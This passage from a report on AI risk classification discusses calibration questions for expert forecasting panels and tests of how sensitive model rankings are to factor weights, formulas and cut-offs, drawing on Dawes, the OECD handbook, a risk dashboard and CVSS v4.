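| Benchmark results | What share of a set of hacking tasks will a company's next model solve? | Days to months | Measures ability, not harm |
| Uplift trials | In a trial with novices, how many more will finish the task with AI than without it? | Months | Expensive, and impossible for the worst attacks |
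| Incident counts | How many ransomware attacks will a named agency record next quarter? | Months | Many attacks stay secret |
| Unpublished past results | What did an earlier model score in a test that the organisers have kept private? | None | Organisers need access to the results |

Benchmark results are the easiest to get. They would show which experts follow the technology closely and which give ranges that are too narrow. But they would not have helped with the malware pilot, because Groups A and B could have predicted every Cybench score correctly and still disagreed about what the scores mean for criminals.

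Uplift trials address that question much more directly. Researchers give the same task to people with and without an AI model and compare the results. If a panel forecast the outcome of such a trial beforehand, an analyst could see whose view of the link between exercises and real attacks the result supported. Murray and colleagues would prefer such trials to benchmark scores, but they note that trials are costly, that some are infeasible (no one can run a realistic trial of state espionage), and that they can measure only models that already exist. Even a few trials a year would be valuable, because each could serve as a calibration question for every panel that answered before the results came out.

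Incident counts are the closest measure of actual harm but the hardest to trust, because attackers publish little about their failures, victims hide attacks to protect their reputations, and ransom payments can vary widely from year to year. A question about incidents therefore has to name the organisation whose count will settle it. Experts must then forecast that organisation's reporting habits as well as the attacks, so the question is a less direct test of what they know about attacks, but still a fair one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) suggest a rougher check of the same type in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. If a risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and the yearly figures do not change, reviewers know that something in the model is wrong and can look for it.

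AI calibration questions become outdated quickly. In May 2024 GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% or more. A May 2024 forecast of the best score in October 2025 would have tested an expert's judgment, but by October 2025 anyone could look up the answer. Once every new model solves nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, every expert will predict a score near 100%, and the question can no longer separate good experts from bad ones. Parts of a benchmark can reach this point at different times. In BountyBench's original tests in 2025, the best scores were 12.5% for detecting flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for patching them.

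An expert's calibration score may also become outdated. Someone who accurately predicted the models of 2024 may have understood one training method and been slow to notice the next. AI panels cannot assume that models stay roughly the same from one meeting to the next, as the volcano committee on Montserrat could with its volcano. They would need new questions at every meeting and should give recent results more weight than old ones.

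A panel could meet every six months and end each meeting with 15 forecasts due before the next: five on benchmarks, five on incident counts and five on trials or on tests that haven't been published. Mixing the sources makes it less likely that one surprise will decide all the answers. After two years the panel would have 60 scored forecasts. Making them would take each member perhaps an hour per meeting, much less than the 50 estimates in the ransomware study took. The organisers could also put the same questions to language models and compare the two records.

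## Sensitivity tests: how far a classification depends on its weights

Even the best panel will get some factor weights wrong. If every plausible set of weights puts an AI model at the same level, those errors don't affect its classification. To find out whether they do, analysts run a sensitivity test, in which they change the weights, or some other choice behind the score, and see which models change level. CORTEX's simulations, for example, varied almost everything except the weights.

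### Where equal weights do well

Crude weights can predict surprisingly well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of turning the same information, such as test scores and college grades, into a prediction. Fitted weights came from a regression, which finds the weights that best match past outcomes, while equal weights did not use past outcomes. Dawes and a colleague also drew 10,000 sets of random weights per study, requiring only that each factor count in the right direction. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

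| What was predicted | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than fitted ones in both groups of students but clearly worse among the patients. A regression fitted to few cases picks up chance patterns along with real ones. Dawes says it needs 15 or 20 cases per factor, and the patient data had about 78 per factor. Frontier AI has no record of catastrophes to fit weights to, so equal weights are a serious alternative to any weights a panel produces.

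They do well because two different weighted sums of the same factors usually rise and fall together. If *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated and have the same spread, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* have a correlation of 0.80, even though the first sum weights *Y* four times as heavily, relative to *X*, as the second. But a higher value of each factor must always count in the same direction, whatever the values of the other factors. The factors also need comparable scales and shouldn't be negatively correlated. Dawes also assumed that people want to pick the better options from a list, such as the best applicants, and don't need to know whether an option meets a fixed standard.

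### Cut-offs and conflicting factors

An AI risk classification has fixed standards, and its factors may well conflict. For instance, the most capable models may have the strongest safeguards, while a weaker model that anybody can download may have more users. If *r* is the correlation between *X* and *Y*, the correlation between the two sums is (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*). The figures in the last column of the table hold if the scores are normally distributed and each cut-off puts half the models in the upper level.

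| Correlation between the factors | Correlation between the two scores | Models that change level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 20% |
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 33% |
| −0.8 | 0 | 50% |

Even when the two scores have a correlation of 0.93, which is high by the standards of psychology, one model in eight changes level. When the factors conflict strongly, one score does not predict the other.

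Dawes's best-known example contains such a conflict. In the 1970s the Denver police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping people from firing back, but opponents feared it would cause worse injuries. Policymakers chose the factors, ballistics experts rated the bullets on them, and the analysts weighted the factors equally because nobody could agree on the weights. The winning bullet stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them, so any positive weights would have favoured it over the old one. But Dawes notes that eight bullets were on the frontier, where no bullet could be better than another on one factor without being worse on the other, so the choice among those eight depended on the weights.

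Factors that rise together cause a milder problem. Suppose help to attackers and autonomy correlate at 0.9, reach is unrelated to both, and all three have equal weights and the same spread. The total then correlates at 0.87 with help to attackers but only 0.46 with reach. *Ratings and Rankings* finds that such correlations usually prevent index developers from giving factors their stated importance, whatever positive weights they choose.

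Reducing the weight of one of two correlated factors isn't always right, though. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) discusses an index of firms' readiness for online business. The share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they could still measure different things. A model's autonomy and the help it gives attackers could likewise rise together and still cause separate harms.

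### A dashboard with an adjustable weight

Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, let the public change a weight and watch the result. Their dashboard rates 18 AI models on 19 benchmarks covering four risks that the EU's code of practice prioritises, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Each model gets a safety score *s* from 0 to 100, based on how it responds to harmful requests and similar tests. The dashboard combines this with a measure of general capability, *c*:

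score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*.

A higher score is better. Users set *w* with a slider. At *w* = 0 the score depends only on safety, and at *w* = 1 it depends only on capability, and less capable models score higher.

In an invented example, a strong model has *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weak model has *s* = 60 and *c* = 20.

| Weight on capability, *w* | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
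| 0 | 80.0 | 60.0 |
| 0.2 | 69.6 | 63.6 |
| 0.3 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| 0.5 | 56.6 | 69.3 |

The scores are equal when (80/60)^(1−*w*) = (80/40)^*w*. Taking logarithms gives *w* = ln(4/3) / (ln(4/3) + ln 2), or about 0.29. The strong model therefore ranks first if capability counts for a quarter, and the weak model ranks first if it counts for a third. Few people could say which of these two weights they meant. It would be easier to ask them whether a 1% fall in *s* should cancel out a 3% rise in 100 − *c*, which is the trade-off at *w* = 0.25.

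The dashboard also divides the scale into fifteen grades, from F− to A+, which average less than seven points wide. Moving the slider from 0 to 0.2 lowers the strong model's score by more than ten points, so its grade is bound to change even though it still leads.

Some weights, including those in the average safety score, can't be adjusted with a slider. This score gives half the weight to reworded requests and half to simulated workplace scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B scores 72.6 on the requests and 72.3 on the scenarios, while Qwen 3.7 Flash scores 80.3 and 64.3, so Llama's average is only slightly higher. If reworded requests counted for 51% or more, Qwen would rank above Llama. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the highest score on both parts, so it would rank first however the weight was split.

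Users can also switch from the average to the worst case, which counts only a model's lowest score on each test item across versions. This lowers the models' scores by 15 to 37 points. Llama drops to 35.8 and Qwen to 49.3, though they tied on average. A test that varied only the weight on capability would not show this gap.

In a survey of 21 users, 16 said they understood how the capability weight affects the ranking, but only 10 said they understood what the score does not represent. Emmerson and colleagues didn't test the users' understanding.

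### Testing a panel's weights

The simplest test varies one weight at a time. Model A, from the three-factor example, has ratings of 0.8 for help to attackers, 0.4 for autonomy and 0.5 for reach. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it scores 0.62, just above the cut-off of 0.60. If the analyst changes one weight and keeps the other two in proportion, Model A stays in the upper level as long as the changed weight is at least 0.44 for help, at most 0.36 for autonomy or at most 0.33 for reach. These limits are easy to explain to a panel. But the test can miss the effect of changing several weights at once. With weights of 0.45, 0.36 and 0.19, each weight is within its limit, yet Model A's score drops to 0.599.

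It is better to use the weights that the panel members actually gave. Suppose five experts give these weights for help, autonomy and reach:

| Expert | Help | Autonomy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The analyst can score every model with each expert's weights separately. To see what a different panel might have decided, they can also draw five experts at random from this list, allowing repeats, score the models with their average weights, and do this thousands of times. The next table shows the results of both tests for Models A and B and for Models P and Q from the discussion of rank reversal.

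| | Score with average weights | Experts who put it in the upper level | Random panels that put it in the upper level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.602 | 3 of 5 | 58% |
| Model Q | 0.599 | 2 of 5 | 45% |
| Model B | 0.542 | 1 of 5 | 3% |
| Model P | 0.524 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

If the panel published only the levels, readers would see Model A in the upper level and the other three in the lower one. The test shows that, on this panel's views, Models B and P belong in the lower level, while Models A and Q are close calls. Whoever designs the classification could decide in advance that close calls go to the upper level, or that assessors must collect more evidence about them. The percentages can't determine how often to err on the side of caution, because that is a value judgment.

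The result depends on where the random weights come from. If the analyst treated every possible set of weights as equally likely, Model B would be in the upper level 38% of the time and Model A 33%, the reverse of what the panel thinks. Drawing weights from the panel's answers avoids this, but can't reveal an error that all five experts share. If the panel answered two kinds of question, such as Swing and trade-offs, the analyst could draw from both sets of weights, so that the test also covers differences caused by the wording.

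The OECD handbook recommends varying much more than the weights, including which indicators are in the index, errors in the data, how analysts fill gaps, how they put indicators on a common scale, and whether they add or multiply them. It distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which shows how much the results vary, from sensitivity analysis, which shows how much of that variation each choice causes. For an AI panel, sensitivity analysis would show whether to spend the next month on better weights or on better tests of autonomy. The handbook found very few studies that considered such uncertainty. It also warns that a result can be robust without being sensible, because the choice of what to measure may be wrong.

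### Harms that need several conditions at once

No set of weights can fix a score that combines the factors in the wrong way. Suppose a harm occurs only if a model is capable enough, its safeguards fail and attackers can get access to it. Each condition is rated from 0 to 1. One model rates 0.6 on all three. Three other models can't cause the harm at all, because each rates 0 on a different condition and 1 on the other two. Whatever the weights, a weighted average scores at least one of these three models above the first.

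The first model is rated 0.6 on capability, access and safeguards, so its weighted sum is 0.6 whatever the weights. Each of the other three models is rated 0 on one factor and 1 on the other two, so it scores 1 minus the weight on the factor rated 0. It ranks below the first model only if that weight is more than 0.4. The three weights can't all be more than 0.4, because they add up to 1. A weighted sum therefore rates at least one of the harmless models as at least as dangerous as the first. Multiplying the ratings gives the first model 0.216 and the other three 0.

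Sums can still do well on ordinary cases. Dawes describes an experiment in which people judged ellipses whose value depended on size, shape and shade. The true value was the sum of the products of each pair of features, yet an equally weighted sum of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with it. Sums are less reliable at the extremes, where one condition is missing. Good safeguards work by removing a condition, so an additive score is likely to misjudge the models with the best safeguards.

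Multiplying scores also requires choosing the right direction for the scale. The dashboard multiplies two measures on which high is good, so a very low value on either makes the overall score low. A model that never did anything harmful but had the greatest possible capability would score 0 at any *w* above 0. That makes sense if either danger is enough to cause harm. If harm requires both bad behaviour and capability, it would be better to multiply the dangers, 100 − *s* and *c*, and treat a low result as good. The choice of formula changes the point at which the strong model scores worse than the weak one.

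| Formula | Weight on capability at which the order flips |
|---|---|
| Multiply safety and lack of capability (the dashboard) | 0.29 |
| Add safety and lack of capability | 0.33 |
| Multiply unsafe behaviour and capability | 0.39 |

At a weight of 0.35, then, the strong model is the better of the two only under the last formula.

The OECD handbook describes a weighted product as a partial remedy, because a high value can still offset a low one, though less easily. If no gain in one area should make up for a loss in another, the handbook recommends methods that use only the order of the items on each indicator. These methods discard the size of the differences, so a risk classification that used them could treat a slightly more capable model the same as one that is ten times as capable.

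### Ranking whole profiles

Experts can avoid factor weights by comparing complete descriptions, or profiles, such as "high help to attackers, low autonomy, many users". Software security has tried this on a large scale. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, with 7.0 or more counting as high and 9.0 or more as critical. Version 3 used a complicated equation. Version 4, released in November 2023, determines severity differently, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's page *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*.

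FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains the new method. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, sorted about 15 million possible profiles into 270 groups. Experts compared profiles representing the groups and said which was more severe. FIRST then ranked the groups with the Elo system, which turns the results of chess games into ratings. Five of the working group's more than 30 members each marked where the boundaries between severity levels should fall, and FIRST averaged their answers. Finally, it fitted the groups into the scores available in each level and added small adjustments for differences within a group.

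The groups can express conditions that must occur together. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification, a flaw gets the worst rating for ease of attack only if attackers can reach it over a network, need no special privileges and need no action by a user. The specification defines 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 such combinations, which gives the 270 groups. CERT/CC, a software security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has published the scheme as decision tables, so users can find a level without the numbers.

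None of FIRST's steps uses records of real attacks, so the ranking shows what experts think. Elo ratings also measure how consistently experts judge one profile to be worse than another, not how much worse they think it is. If all the experts consider one profile very slightly worse than another, their ratings can end up far apart. The design of the 270 groups, set before the comparisons began, determined which differences the experts could rank. FIRST says that the base score measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk.

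*Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier test in which 12 experts ranked 66 profiles that covered 90% of published flaws. The experts took 3.5 hours on average, and one took more than eight. On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of the pairs of profiles, and in 14.4% of pairs each thought a different profile was worse. The CVSS version 3 equation still matched the group's combined ranking well. Its scores were on average only 0.13 points from the nearest set of scores that fitted the ranking, and never more than 0.40 away. A formula can therefore represent a panel's opinion without anyone ranking every profile, although these experts helped to maintain CVSS and knew its scores well.

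For AI, three factors with three levels each would give 27 profiles and 351 pairs. In 189 of these pairs, one profile is at least as high as the other on every factor, so the panel would only have to judge the remaining 162, or fewer with a sorting program. Seven factors would give 2,187 profiles, so the panel would need to group them, as FIRST did. It would also have to rank new profiles whenever models exceeded the top level of a factor.

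Dawes raises a deeper objection to ranking profiles, which requires experts to combine factors into an overall judgment. He concluded that experts are much better at choosing and rating factors than at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgments didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on their feature ratings did.

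Dawes also offers a partial solution. A simple weighted sum fitted to each judge's answers usually predicted better than the judge did, probably because it applied the judge's own policy more consistently. A panel could rank about 30 profiles, fit both a sum and a product to the rankings, and discuss the profiles that neither formula ranks correctly. This takes an afternoon and gives experts a chance to notice conditions that have to occur together.

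### Deriving importance from a causal model

A causal model, such as the cyber risk models from the team led by SaferAI, lets the analyst calculate each factor's importance from the experts' estimates.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use a model for an attack, 20% get past its safeguards, 5% of those succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Cutting the share who get past the safeguards to 2% would save $9 million. Making the model less capable, so that 3% rather than 5% of those who get past succeed, would save $4 million. Over these ranges, safeguards are 2.25 times as important as capability.

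But if the better safeguards are already in place, the harm is $1 million and the same cut in capability saves only $0.4 million. Capability's importance in dollars has fallen by nine tenths, even though nobody's judgment about it has changed. A fixed weight can't reflect this, so it makes more sense to assign levels from the estimated harm and use the importance figures to decide what to measure or improve first.

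However, a causal model requires experts to answer many more questions than a set of weights does, and it assigns zero risk to any route to harm that the modellers leave out. Missing a route is a particular risk with AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* notes that engineers can calculate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers, but that neural networks don't divide into parts like these. AI systems may also fail in ways that no diagram includes. The paper's framework therefore traces paths from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools to harms in society, and uses broad bands of likelihood and severity, often a factor of ten wide, instead of exact probabilities.

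Bands that wide can make a model's level uncertain, depending on where the cut-off is. If the 5% success rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 15%, the expected harm in the example is between $3 million and $30 million. With a cut-off at $10 million, the model could belong in either level, but with one at $100 million, it would clearly belong in the lower level.
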